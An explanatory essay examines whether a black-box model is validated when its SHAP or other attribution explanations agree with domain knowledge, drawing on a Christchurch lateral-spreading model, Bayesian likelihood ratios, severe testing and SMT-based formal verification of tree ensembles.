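# Does an explanation that agrees with domain knowledge validate a black-box model?

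## What does it mean to validate a model by its explanation?

Validating a machine-learning model by its explanation means finding out which inputs the model relies on, checking whether an expert would have picked the same ones, and treating a match as a reason to trust the model. The practice belongs to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the branch of machine learning that develops methods for describing how trained models reach their outputs. People mostly apply it to black-box models, where nobody can tell directly from a trained model's structure how it turns inputs into outputs.

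A typical case comes from earthquake engineering. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024), in *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, trained a model on 6,505 locations from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of soil that shaking has turned from solid to liquid. The model used five facts about each site (distance to the nearest river, ground slope, elevation, groundwater depth, and peak ground acceleration, which measures how hard the ground shook) to predict whether the ground would move more than 0.3 metres. It was right on 84.21% of the 975 sites set aside for testing, compared with about 57% for always predicting no.

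The researchers then ran an explanation method called SHAP. It showed that closeness to a river and shallow groundwater pushed the model towards predicting movement, which is what a geotechnical engineer would expect. They also trained versions with added measurements of soil strength and type, and their abstract presents the importance of those measurements in the model as "validating its alignment with domain understanding". (The same analysis showed the model treating very strong shaking as a sign of safety, which the paper reports openly.)

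Medicine has the same pattern. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, a 2026 paper on clinical risk prediction, reports that its model's ranking of features "aligns with clinical knowledge". Ten clinicians gave the SHAP summary plots 4.5 out of 5 for visual clarity and clinical utility, but they did not rate whether the model was right.

### What an attribution method computes

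The Christchurch model is a fairly mild example of a black box. It adds up the outputs of 52 decision trees, each built to reduce the errors left by the earlier trees. The trees can be printed, but nobody can tell from looking at 52 diagrams, up to six levels deep, how groundwater affects the model's overall output. A deep neural network is even harder to understand because it has far more parameters.

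The usual way around this is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its share in the model's output. For an image, the scores belong to pixels or patches, and researchers draw them over the picture as a heatmap, or saliency map. A simple saliency map colours each pixel by how strongly the output would respond to a small change in it. Integrated gradients refines this by adding up those responses along a path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the real image. Another common method, LIME, makes many small variations on one input and fits a simple model to the black box's outputs for them. All of these methods are post hoc, meaning that they work on a finished model and leave it unchanged.

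SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payout among players who had earned it together. In SHAP the players are the input features and the payout is the prediction. Write $F$ for the full set of features and $v(S)$ for the output to expect from the model when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

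$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, the change in the expected output when $i$ is added to the features already known. The fraction weights this contribution by the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, so the sum is the average marginal contribution over all orders.

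Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values sampled from the dataset, runs the model on each filled-in version and averages the outputs. When every feature is missing, this average is the baseline from which SHAP measures the features' contributions.

Hsiao and colleagues give a small invented example. A site lies 150 metres from a river, has groundwater at 1.5 metres and experiences shaking of 0.35 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. A model scores its risk from 0 to 100. The expected score is 50 when nothing is known about the site, 70 when only the distance is known, 5 when only the shaking is known and 20 when only the groundwater is known. It is 45 with distance and groundwater, 50 with distance and shaking, and 40 with shaking and groundwater. With all three known, the score is 60.

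Three features can arrive in six orders, and each order splits the same ten-point rise differently:

| Order of arrival | Distance | Shaking | Groundwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, shaking, groundwater | +20 | −20 | +10 |
| Distance, groundwater, shaking | +20 | +15 | −25 |
| Shaking, distance, groundwater | +45 | −45 | +10 |
| Shaking, groundwater, distance | +20 | −45 | +35 |
| Groundwater, distance, shaking | +25 | +15 | −30 |
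| Groundwater, shaking, distance | +20 | +20 | −30 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +25 | −10 | −5 |

In the first row, for instance, distance raises the score from 50 to 70, shaking lowers it to 50, and groundwater raises it to 60. The averages, +25, −10 and −5, sum to 10, the gap between the baseline and the prediction. SHAP values always sum to this gap, and a large part of the method's appeal is that it accounts for the whole prediction.

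Groundwater lowers the score by 30 points when it is added first and raises it by 35 when it is added after shaking alone. The SHAP value of −5 averages over both, so a reader who sees only that average would take groundwater for a minor factor in this prediction. All eight scores are outputs of the model, and the calculation uses no record of whether the ground moved.

A set of SHAP values for one prediction is a local explanation. For example, one site in the real Christchurch data lay 6 metres from the river, with groundwater about a metre down. The model gave it a 93.1% chance of spreading, with distance to the river contributing most, and the researchers judged that this fitted established knowledge. A global explanation usually averages the size of each feature's SHAP values over many sites. In the Christchurch model, shaking had the highest average at 0.84, elevation had 0.66 and slope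 had the lowest at 0.19. Because these averages ignore plus and minus signs, an engineer can learn from them that shaking matters a great deal to the model, but not whether stronger shaking raises or lowers the predicted chance of spreading.

### Four questions in one

Calling a model valid because its explanation makes sense conflates four questions: whether the model's predictions are accurate, whether the explanation is faithful to the model, whether the explanation agrees with domain knowledge, and whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. A model can pass on one and fail on another, and each needs a different kind of check.

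The most familiar way to validate a model is to check its accuracy. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, define reliability as how well a model's predictions match what actually happens. Checking this requires observed outcomes, preferably from places and times not in its training data. A single average is rarely enough, and Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, ask for several measures, including worst-case error, broken down by subgroup. In one part of Christchurch, for example, the model that was 84% accurate overall found only a quarter of the test sites where the ground had spread.

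An explanation is faithful to the degree that it correctly reports what the model computes, whether or not the model is right about the world. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) calls this property correctness and collects ways of testing it. One test removes inputs in the order the explanation ranks them and measures how fast the output changes. The output should change faster under a faithful ranking than under a random one. This test requires no domain expert. A model trained on flawed data may have learned relationships that make no sense, and a faithful explanation will report them.

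An explanation agrees with domain knowledge when it matches what a field already holds about how its quantities are related. This agreement is also called plausibility, alignment or, by Nauta and colleagues, coherence. Researchers sometimes measure it, for example as the overlap between the region a saliency map highlights and the region a radiologist outlined. A more informal check is for someone to look at the plot and judge whether it is reasonable. *Opening the Black-Box* (2024), a review of XAI in remote sensing, describes a crop-modelling study that did both. Five experts scored the importance of the features, the researchers compared those scores with SHAP's, and the experts then said how much they agreed with the model's explanations.

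The remaining question is whether the model represents the mechanism behind the phenomenon. Oh and Jin separate this question from the other three because assessing reliability or faithfulness doesn't involve the phenomenon's causal or mechanistic organisation. A model may predict landslides very well using distance to the river without representing how soil loses its strength or why the shape of the land lets it slide. Finding out whether it represents the mechanism requires other evidence, such as independent theory or an intervention on the phenomenon itself.

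An expert who recognises the features in a SHAP plot has shown only that the explanation agrees with domain knowledge. Answering any of the other questions requires further premises, starting with the explanation being faithful to the model. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why do explanations fail?* that a successful explanation needs an accurate prediction, a faithful explainer and a user who understands it. When an explanation looks odd, the fault may lie in the model or in the explanation method, and the plot alone cannot show which. The same uncertainty exists when the explanation looks fine, but then it gives nobody a reason to investigate.

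Some writers define verification without reference to explanations. The glossary in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), for example, defines it as qualified experts testing a model's predictions against established knowledge and real-world outcomes, which requires no claims about the system's internals.

### How common is it?

The most commonly cited figures on how often people use plausibility to evaluate explanations come from *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), which rejects it as a criterion. It reports that plausibility was the most common criterion among 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, used in 68 of them (37.6%), and that 8 of 25 practitioners (32%) chose an explanation method for its plausibility.

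The 181 papers come from the review by Nauta and colleagues, which covered 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 181 (58%) tested the method quantitatively, while 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that look reasonable. Looking reasonable is also a form of agreement, though not a measured one. Counting those papers would bring the share that relied on agreement to roughly half of the 312.

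The 32% figure comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Its 25 participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, and said which explanation they would rely on and why. In 32% of cases, the reason was that one explanation matched intuition better. In 33%, it was that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it, and in 23%, it was that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. These appear to be shares of the reasons given rather than of participants, since neither 33% nor 23% of 25 is a whole number.

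The larger problem with using either figure here is that both describe how people judge explanation methods. Nauta and colleagues deliberately left out work that uses explanations to investigate a model, which is the practice at issue. So the counts show that researchers habitually treat a sensible-looking explanation as a good one, but not how often anyone then calls the model valid.

In remote sensing, *Opening the Black-Box* found that XAI was most often used for what it calls control, which includes assessing whether a proposed model is reliable. Most of the literature relied on anecdotal evidence, often hand-picked examples. Fifteen studies tested their explanations with functional metrics, and one ran a user study. A newer review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, covers 61 studies. The most common approach was to assess the explanations qualitatively (27 studies),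 followed by expert or clinician review (12). Eight studies evaluated the explanations quantitatively, but none of these evaluations met the review's definition of a formal faithfulness test.

The share of studies that report explanations varies a good deal across medicine. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models in cardiac surgery, describes SHAP as "now routinely reported". *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found 64 studies of intensive-care sepsis models that reported some explanation method, most often SHAP and usually as a global ranking of features. In kidney disease, only 16 of the 169 studies in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reported any explanation method.

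Independent experts seem to be scarce in explainable AI research. According to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), about 0.7% of papers on explainable AI include an evaluation with human participants, and several of those used just two or three domain experts. So in many papers, the expert who recognises the features is probably one of the authors.

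### Why the inference attracts people

Checking a model's explanation is attractive partly because test accuracy may not carry over to new conditions. Hsiao and colleagues note that machine-learning models do well on cases similar to their training data but may fail on others, and all of their test sites came from the same earthquake as their training sites. Engineers know a fair amount about how soil behaves in other earthquakes, so a model that relies on the same quantities they do seems more likely to hold up elsewhere. People also judge one another this way, giving more credit for a right answer that comes with the right reasons. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* finds that the use of plausibility rests partly on the premises that plausible explanations go with better predictions and that they indicate the model has learned the features humans use.

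In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define explainability as being able to map an interpretation of a model onto existing domain knowledge. They see little or no scientific value in a model that nobody can even partly understand or check against such knowledge. In *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, Mengaldo (2024) proposes comparing the "machine view", the data that were important to the model, with the "human view" of the same problem. Differences between the two may lead to discoveries, and the comparison can also help validate results in critical uses such as medicine. Mengaldo requires, among other conditions, that the machine view be accurate, and warns that practitioners tend to assume it is when often it is not.

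It is reasonable to assume that if a model has learned the right features and the explanation method is faithful, the explanation should look right to an expert. Someone who validates a model by its explanation reasons in reverse, concluding from an explanation that looks right that the model has learned the right features. How strongly the explanation supports that conclusion depends on how often a model with the wrong features would have produced an equally acceptable explanation.

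## How much evidence does agreement give?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this dependence exact. Call a model sound if the relationships it relies on will hold wherever people intend to use it, and flawed if some of them will not. Once an explanation has agreed with domain knowledge, the odds that the model is sound are

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{agreement})}{P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{agreement})}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})}\times\frac{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{flawed})}$$

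The first fraction on the right is the odds before anyone looked at the explanation. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable agreement is if the model is sound than if it is flawed. That ratio contains all the evidence that agreement provides. A sound model would probably agree, but a flawed one may be almost as likely to agree, and then agreement is very weak evidence.

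Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 200 models are sound and 100 are flawed, and that explanations agree with domain knowledge for 90 of the sound models and 60 of the flawed ones. A model picked at random has a 0.5 probability of being sound. If its explanation agrees, it is one of 150 models, 90 of them sound, so that probability rises to 0.6. If its explanation disagrees, it is one of 50 models, 40 of them flawed, so the probability that it is flawed rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Agreement changes the probability less than disagreement does because it is more common, occurring in three quarters of the models.

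Now suppose that only 5 of the flawed models agree. Agreement then leaves 95 candidates, 90 of them sound, so the probability that a model is sound rises to about 0.95. The two cases differ in how often flawed models agree, but a single model's SHAP plot doesn't show this and could look identical in both.

### Why flawed models tend to agree

The 60% figure is invented, but the real one is probably often high, mainly because the expected relationship is usually in the data. If ground near a river spreads more often, the training data will reflect that, and a model that ignores it will predict worse. So most models that fit the data well will have learned the relationship, including a model that has also learned something false about strong shaking. Once an engineer knows that the Christchurch model is fairly accurate on test sites, learning that it uses distance to the river adds little evidence.

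The comparison with domain knowledge also tends to be coarse. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* includes interviews with 25 data scientists about how they compare explanations. Twenty-one considered the set of top features the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Nineteen cared about the sign of each contribution. Almost none compared the sizes of the scores across methods, because 24 thought they were not comparable.

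The Christchurch model has only five inputs, and engineers already connect all of them with lateral spreading, so its top five features would have looked plausible whatever the model had learned. Even requiring a plausible feature in first place would be a weak test, because if an engineer would accept three of the five there, a random ranking would pass 60% of the time. Matching signs don't establish the size or shape of each effect. Where the governing equations are known, researchers can measure how much the size and shape could still vary.

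Averaging makes an agreement check even easier to pass. Suppose a model responds correctly to shaking at 95 of 100 sites, and equally strongly in the wrong direction at the other five. Its average response has the right sign and 90% of the right size. An engineer would be especially concerned about those five sites if they were the ones that shook hardest.

Experts also often decide what they expected after seeing the plot. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that visual inspection can be a Rorschach test that reinforces a researcher's biases. Domain knowledge is rich enough to make it easy to justify a result afterwards. If elevation had topped the Christchurch ranking instead of shaking, an engineer could have justified that by pointing out that low ground tends to be wet.

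*Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A clinician uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from images, and the explanations highlight build-ups of fat in the liver. The clinician recognises fatty liver, a known metabolic condition, and assumes that the model has learned to detect it too. But the highlighted pixels show only which part of the image the model used, and the model could have learned some other pattern there.

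### Picking the explanation that agrees

The calculation so far assumes that the analyst ran one explanation method and would have reported the result either way. Suppose instead that the analyst tries five methods and reports one that agrees. Each method agrees 90% of the time for a sound model and 60% of the time for a flawed one, and the methods err independently. The analyst can report agreement if at least one method agrees, which has probability $1-0.1^5$, or 0.99999, for a sound model and $1-0.4^5$, or about 0.990, for a flawed one. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.01, so the probability of soundness stays close to 0.5.

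A reader who assumed that the published explanation was the only test would put the probability that the model is sound at 0.6. If the reader then learned that the other four methods had all disagreed with domain knowledge, the five results together would favour a flaw by about 170 to 1, because each disagreement is four times as probable from a flawed model as from a sound one.

In the interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 22 of the 25 data scientists said they almost always use more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In 86% of responses to the paper's survey on conflicting explanations, the respondent either settled the conflict arbitrarily or did not know how to settle it. One interviewee described two explanations of the same loan denial by the same model. A bankruptcy counted towards the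 denial in the first explanation and against it in the second. The interviewee would trust the prediction given the first explanation but not given the second.

Analysts can also choose among models. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, measured how much this choice can change an explanation. On each of 23 datasets, they trained a standard random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and noted which feature SHAP ranked first. They then ran an automated search for other models for an hour and examined those that were more accurate than the forest. The feature stayed in the top three in all of these models on about a third of the datasets, and dropped out of the top three in almost all of them on a similar share. In a dataset on cardiac disease, several of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of a patient's height.

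A second search was for models with both the desired explanation and high accuracy. On susceptible datasets, it found a suitable model in six minutes on average. Datasets were more susceptible when their features carried overlapping information, which is common in earth science. For instance, low ground near a river usually has shallow groundwater.

Sharma and colleagues focus mostly on deliberate manipulation, but they note that lack of time or experience can lead to the same result. An analyst who keeps adjusting a model until its SHAP plot makes sense has done much the same search without meaning to mislead anyone.

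### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that agreement between data and a claim is poor evidence if the method was practically guaranteed to find such agreement. A claim passes a severe test only if the data agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well if the claim were false. Mayo calls evidence that fails even a minimal version of this standard "bad evidence, no test".

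One of Mayo's examples comes from the nineteenth-century philosopher C. S. Peirce. A Dr Playfair had found a formula that linked the specific gravities of elements to their atomic weights, though in half the cases he had to modify it after seeing the data. Peirce paired the specific gravities with the atomic weights of other elements, so that any match had to be a coincidence, and found about as many matches as Playfair had. In effect, Peirce estimated the denominator of the likelihood ratio. A similar test for a black-box model could deliberately build flawed models and count how many have explanations that an expert accepts.

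Mayo (2025), however, does not think a likelihood ratio is enough. *Severe Testing* criticises Bayes factor tests, which use this ratio to grade the evidence for one hypothesis over another. On the usual scale, the illustrative ratio of 1.5 would be "anecdotal" evidence (1 to 3) and the ratio of 18 would be "strong" (10 to 30). One of Mayo's objections is that such a test gives the same grade whether the researcher chose the hypothesis in advance or found it by searching the data. The five-method calculation avoids this problem only because it takes the evidence to be "at least one of five methods agreed". If it included only the published explanation, the ratio would still be 1.5.

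Mayo also objects that the strength of the evidence depends on which rival the researcher compares the claim with. Seeing one white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it counts overwhelmingly for "90% of swans are white" against that rival. But it does almost nothing to rule out that only 30% are white. Similarly, agreement may be impressive evidence that a model has learned more than noise, but no evidence against its having learned the usual relationships plus a wrong response to strong shaking. In the worked example, "flawed" has to cover very different kinds of fault, so the 60% is an average weighted by how common each kind is. This would make it hard to estimate for a real model.

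Leavitt and Morcos make a similar complaint about interpretability research, which they say has too few hypotheses with concrete null and alternative outcomes. They want researchers to keep using intuition, but as a source of falsifiable hypotheses. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) take up the point in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*. They observe that a heatmap highlighting a cat's ears makes sense to a person, but does not prove that the network based its decision on the ears. They also warn that judging explanations by eye makes it easy to cherry-pick samples and methods.

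An expectation must be specific enough to fail before it can be tested. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies road scenes as safe or dangerous. A researcher might hypothesize that whenever an image contains both a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, at least 80% of the attribution falls on the crossing, and then count the images where this is false. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for claims used to debug models. Such a claim would need a stable causal unit inside the model, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. The paper argues that structural limitations keep current causal methods from meeting this ideal.

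### What an explanation can rule out

How many different models could have produced the same explanation? Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, answer this mathematically, in a paper that first appeared in 2025. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that the model could be, as far as the user knows, such as all decision trees. The user sees the prediction $f(x_0)$ for one input $x_0$, and then an explanation $\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)$. Each narrows the set:

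$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

We can test whether the second step taught the user anything by drawing a random sample of other inputs and comparing the patterns of predictions that the functions in each set could give on it. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, there is a positive probability that $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ allows fewer patterns than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. It is uninformative if the two sets almost surely allow the same patterns, because the user then can't conclude anything with certainty about the model's predictions on the sample beyond what the original prediction already established.

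Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can enclose each of the other sampled points in a region small enough to exclude all points that share a coordinate with $x_0$, and assign any output there. So the tree can match any pattern of predictions on the sample without changing the SHAP values at $x_0$.

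If an engineer knew only that the model was a decision tree, its SHAP values at the Christchurch site 6 metres from the river would be compatible with any predictions at the other 974 test sites, provided that none of them shared an exact input value with the Christchurch site. More explanations would not help, because the result also holds for any finite number of them.

Other methods behave similarly. A gradient, which a simple saliency map shows, is uninformative for differentiable functions in general. Limiting the function's steepness does not fix this, because the slope could still change immediately beside $x_0$. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how quickly the slope can change. SHAP becomes informative for trees whose depth has a known limit.

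The Christchurch model has such a limit, since a single tree of depth at most 312 could represent the sum of its 52 small trees. But the proof's argument applies only to samples of more than $2^K$ points, where $K$ is the maximum depth. For $K=312$ that is about $10^{94}$ points. A sharper argument might need far fewer, but meeting the formal definition does not guarantee that an explanation is informative in practice.

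The theorems assume tabular data, exactly computed explanations and a data distribution with positive density across the input space. For SHAP, they cover the common version that fills in missing features from their overall distribution. The density assumption matters for the positive results. If two features are always equal, for instance, SHAP can be uninformative even for simple step functions on a grid.

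The theorem's most important limit here is that it covers only what a user can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave ruling functions out with high probability to future work. A tree that keeps one site's SHAP values and scrambles the predictions everywhere else is possible, but ordinary training is very unlikely to produce it. So the theorem does not show that the likelihood ratio is 1, but it does mean that, for a rich class of models, a higher ratio has to rest on some knowledge of which models training tends to produce. Günther and colleagues still consider explanations a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code. They worry about high-risk uses, where people expect to draw reliable conclusions.

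### When the explanation disagrees

In the worked example, the explanations of 50 models disagreed with domain knowledge, and 10 of those models were sound. A sound model's explanation can disagree because the explanation method misreports what the model computes, or because the domain knowledge is wrong, incomplete or about different conditions. So an odd-looking SHAP plot is a good reason to investigate a model before deciding whether to reject it.

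*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes a case where a surprising explanation proved useful. Klein and colleagues trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. Researchers have traditionally focused on the β-cells of the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells in the pancreas. The best-performing model relied on α-cells, δ-cells and nerve structures instead.

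Klein and colleagues used the explanations to decide what to measure, including the distance from fat cells to the islets. After controlling for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells. This supports an association, but the idea that fat cells affect how the islets work is still a hypothesis. If the team had required the model to rely on β-cells, they would have rejected their best model.

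An analyst can also be too forgiving, accepting every agreement at face value but blaming every disagreement on the explanation method and trying another one. Sound and flawed models will then both end up with an explanation that agrees with domain knowledge, so the likelihood ratio will be close to 1.

Mayo describes something similar in the Duke University trials of personalised cancer treatment (2007 to 2010). According to a student who raised concerns, the developers of the prediction model validated it only on the samples that fitted it best and removed over half of the original samples. Researchers elsewhere kept the training and test data separate and found that the predictions were no better than chance. The developers dismissed this finding, saying that the critics had not used their method.

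### When weak evidence adds up

Defenders of explanation methods can accept most of this and reply that weak evidence accumulates. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 is still above 1, and science often builds a strong case from individually weak results. Oh argues that explanations can justify scientific conclusions even though they are approximations, as long as researchers acknowledge their limits and test them empirically. Critics say that explanations invite confirmation bias, and Oh answers that human experts are prone to it too. The sciences have ways to manage that bias without giving up expert judgement. I think this is a good answer to anyone who wants to abandon explanations altogether, but it depends on researchers running the further tests.

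If the tests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Independence here means that, once we know whether the model is sound, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of another. Five agreements with a ratio of 1.5 each give a combined ratio of 7.6, which raises the probability that the model is sound from 0.5 to 0.88. This assumes that the analyst reports all five results instead of picking the best.

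Five explanation methods applied to one model probably don't meet that condition, because some faults may be invisible to all of them. Suppose that half of the flawed models have a fault of this kind, and so agree 90% of the time, just as sound models do. The other half agree 30% of the time. The average for flawed models is still 60%, so a single agreement counts for as much as before. Further agreements count for much less:

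| Methods that all agree | Probability of soundness, independent tests | Probability of soundness, half the flaws hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The last column never exceeds two thirds, however many methods the analyst adds, because the methods eventually expose nearly all of the visible faults but none of the hidden ones.

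Developers can train a model so that explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making the amount of disagreement between methods a controllable parameter of the model. Agreement trained into a model may be convenient for users, but it doesn't independently confirm anything.

Studies can keep agreeing without the evidence getting stronger, as happened with hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies repeatedly found that women who took the therapy had less heart disease, and many doctors came to think it unethical to give women a placebo instead. A large randomised trial then found that the therapy increased the risk. The women who took it in the observational studies were already healthier and better educated, and, as Mayo points out, those studies were unlikely to reveal that bias however often researchers repeated them.

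Mayo uses bathroom scales to show how agreeing results can strengthen each other. Three different scales all show that Mayo has gained about four pounds on a trip. All three also correctly show three extra pounds when Mayo holds three one-pound books. It would be very strange for scales that pass this check to be wrong by the same amount only when nobody knows the true weight.

Agreement among SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients on the same model is weaker evidence than agreement among three tested scales, unless someone has first shown that these methods can detect the kind of flaw in question. For the Christchurch model, better additional evidence would come from its predictions for a different earthquake, or from directly checking how its output changes as the shaking gets stronger.

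## Can a model break physical rules while its explanations look sound?

Researchers have run this direct check on models of the Christchurch earthquake, and every model formally broke at least one basic geotechnical rule. The SHAP plot for one of these violations looks quite reasonable.

### The fault that SHAP caught

The explanations in the 2024 study did reveal a serious fault. Hsiao and colleagues plotted each site's SHAP value for shaking against how hard the site had shaken. The values should rise as the shaking gets stronger, but the hardest-shaken sites formed a cluster with large negative values.

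These SHAP values are in log-odds, the scale on which the model adds up its trees' outputs. A total of 0 means a 50% chance of spreading, and a positive total means more than 50%. At one site, shaking of 0.376 g contributed +1.29. At another, stronger shaking of 0.532 g contributed −2.05 and helped bring the predicted chance of spreading down to 23%. The first site had spread and the second had not, so the model was right both times.

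The model had learned this pattern from its training data, in which 46% of sites with shaking between 0.370 and 0.375 g had spread, compared with 17% of those above 0.52 g.

SHAP also helped explain why the model missed most of the spreading in one part of the city. At a site there, distance to the river contributed −1.6, because the Avon River was 2.1 kilometres away. But a small stream ran nearby, and the distance measurements had left it out.

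The "alignment with domain understanding" concerned the added soil measurements. A version of the model with four of them responded to them roughly as an engineer would expect. But they contributed little, and test accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 82.8%. Shaking was still the most important input, and Hsiao and colleagues report that the model still responded to it in the wrong way.

### Searching every possible input

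A SHAP plot covers only the sites in the dataset. Krishna Kumar, a co-author of the 2024 study, wanted to know whether a model would break a physical rule at any site at all. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, wrote four specifications, which are physical rules precise enough to test on a model:

| Rule | When it applies | What the model must do |
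|---|---|---|
| Groundwater | Groundwater is deeper than 5 m | Predict no spreading |
| Shaking | Shaking increases and nothing else changes | Never lower the predicted risk |
| Distance | The nearest free face is over 2.5 km away and shaking is below 0.35 g | Predict no spreading |
| Flat ground | As for distance, and the slope is below 0.1% | Predict no spreading |

A free face is an open edge, such as a riverbank, that the ground can slide towards.

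These rules can be checked for every input because a set of decision trees is a finite object. Each tree compares inputs with thresholds and ends in a fixed number, so it is equivalent to a nested if-statement. Write $g$ for groundwater depth, $\ell$ for distance to a free face, $s$ for slope and $p$ for shaking. The model's log-odds are then

$$f(g,\ell,s,p)=\beta_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t(g,\ell,s,p)$$

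where $\beta_0$ is a constant and $h_t$ is the output of tree $t$. Kumar gives this formula to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To test the groundwater rule, the solver looks for an input with $g>5$ and $f>0$. If one exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample. If none exists, the rule holds for every input in the range that Kumar specified, which covers all but two of the 7,291 sites in the data.

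Kumar illustrates this with a two-tree model. The first tree outputs 0.3 or 0.5 when groundwater is shallower than 2.5 metres, and −0.1 or 0.05 when it is deeper. It gives the higher number in each pair when shaking is at least 0.42 g. The second tree outputs 0.2 within a kilometre of a free face and −0.3 farther away. The constant is zero.

Any groundwater deeper than 5 metres is also deeper than 2.5 metres, so the solver can discard half of the first tree. That leaves four possible totals:

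| | Free face within 1 km (+0.2) | Free face farther away (−0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Shaking below 0.42 g (−0.1) | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| Shaking of 0.42 g or more (+0.05) | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Two of the totals are positive, so the model breaks the rule. One counterexample is a site with groundwater at 5.5 metres, a free face 500 metres away and shaking of 0.45 g. Its total is 0.25, which corresponds to a 56% chance of spreading.

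Both trees respond to every input in the right direction. Deeper groundwater and greater distance never raise the score, and stronger shaking never lowers it. A SHAP plot for the counterexample would therefore show distance and shaking raising the score for spreading and groundwater lowering it, as an engineer would expect. The model still breaks the rule because groundwater lowers the score too little to outweigh the other two inputs.

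Kumar's real model has 100 trees with 2,380 end points in total, but the solver took at most about a second per rule. Proving that a model obeys the shaking rule is harder because the solver has to compare two inputs that differ only in shaking, which took 480 seconds for one model. A shortcut is to check each tree separately, which took 0.6 seconds. If no tree's output falls as shaking increases, their sum can't fall either. But the shortcut can't prove a violation, because other trees may compensate for one whose output falls.

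### What the solver found

Kumar tested explainable boosting machines and ordinary boosted trees, the type of model used in the 2024 study. An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that learns a separate curve for each input, plus a surface for some pairs of inputs, and adds up their values. Some versions of both had monotone constraints, which force the prediction to move in only one direction as an input increases.

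| Model | Test accuracy | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | 82.5% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Boosted trees, monotone in groundwater, distance and shaking | 69.3% | Broken | Satisfied | Broken | Broken |
| Additive model, unconstrained | 80.1% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Additive model, monotone in shaking | 70.5% | Broken | Satisfied | Broken | Broken |
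| Additive model, monotone in all four inputs | 67.2% | Broken | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

In the unconstrained trees, the solver found a counterexample in which raising the shaking from 0.42 to 0.52 g lowered the log-odds by 0.15. This confirmed the effect of shaking that SHAP had suggested.

Monotone constraints fixed the shaking rule because that rule is about the direction of an effect. The groundwater rule requires the predicted risk to be below 50% once the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, and a constraint that stops deeper groundwater from raising the risk can't ensure that. The constrained trees still predicted spreading at a site with groundwater at 5.014 metres, 11 metres from a free face.

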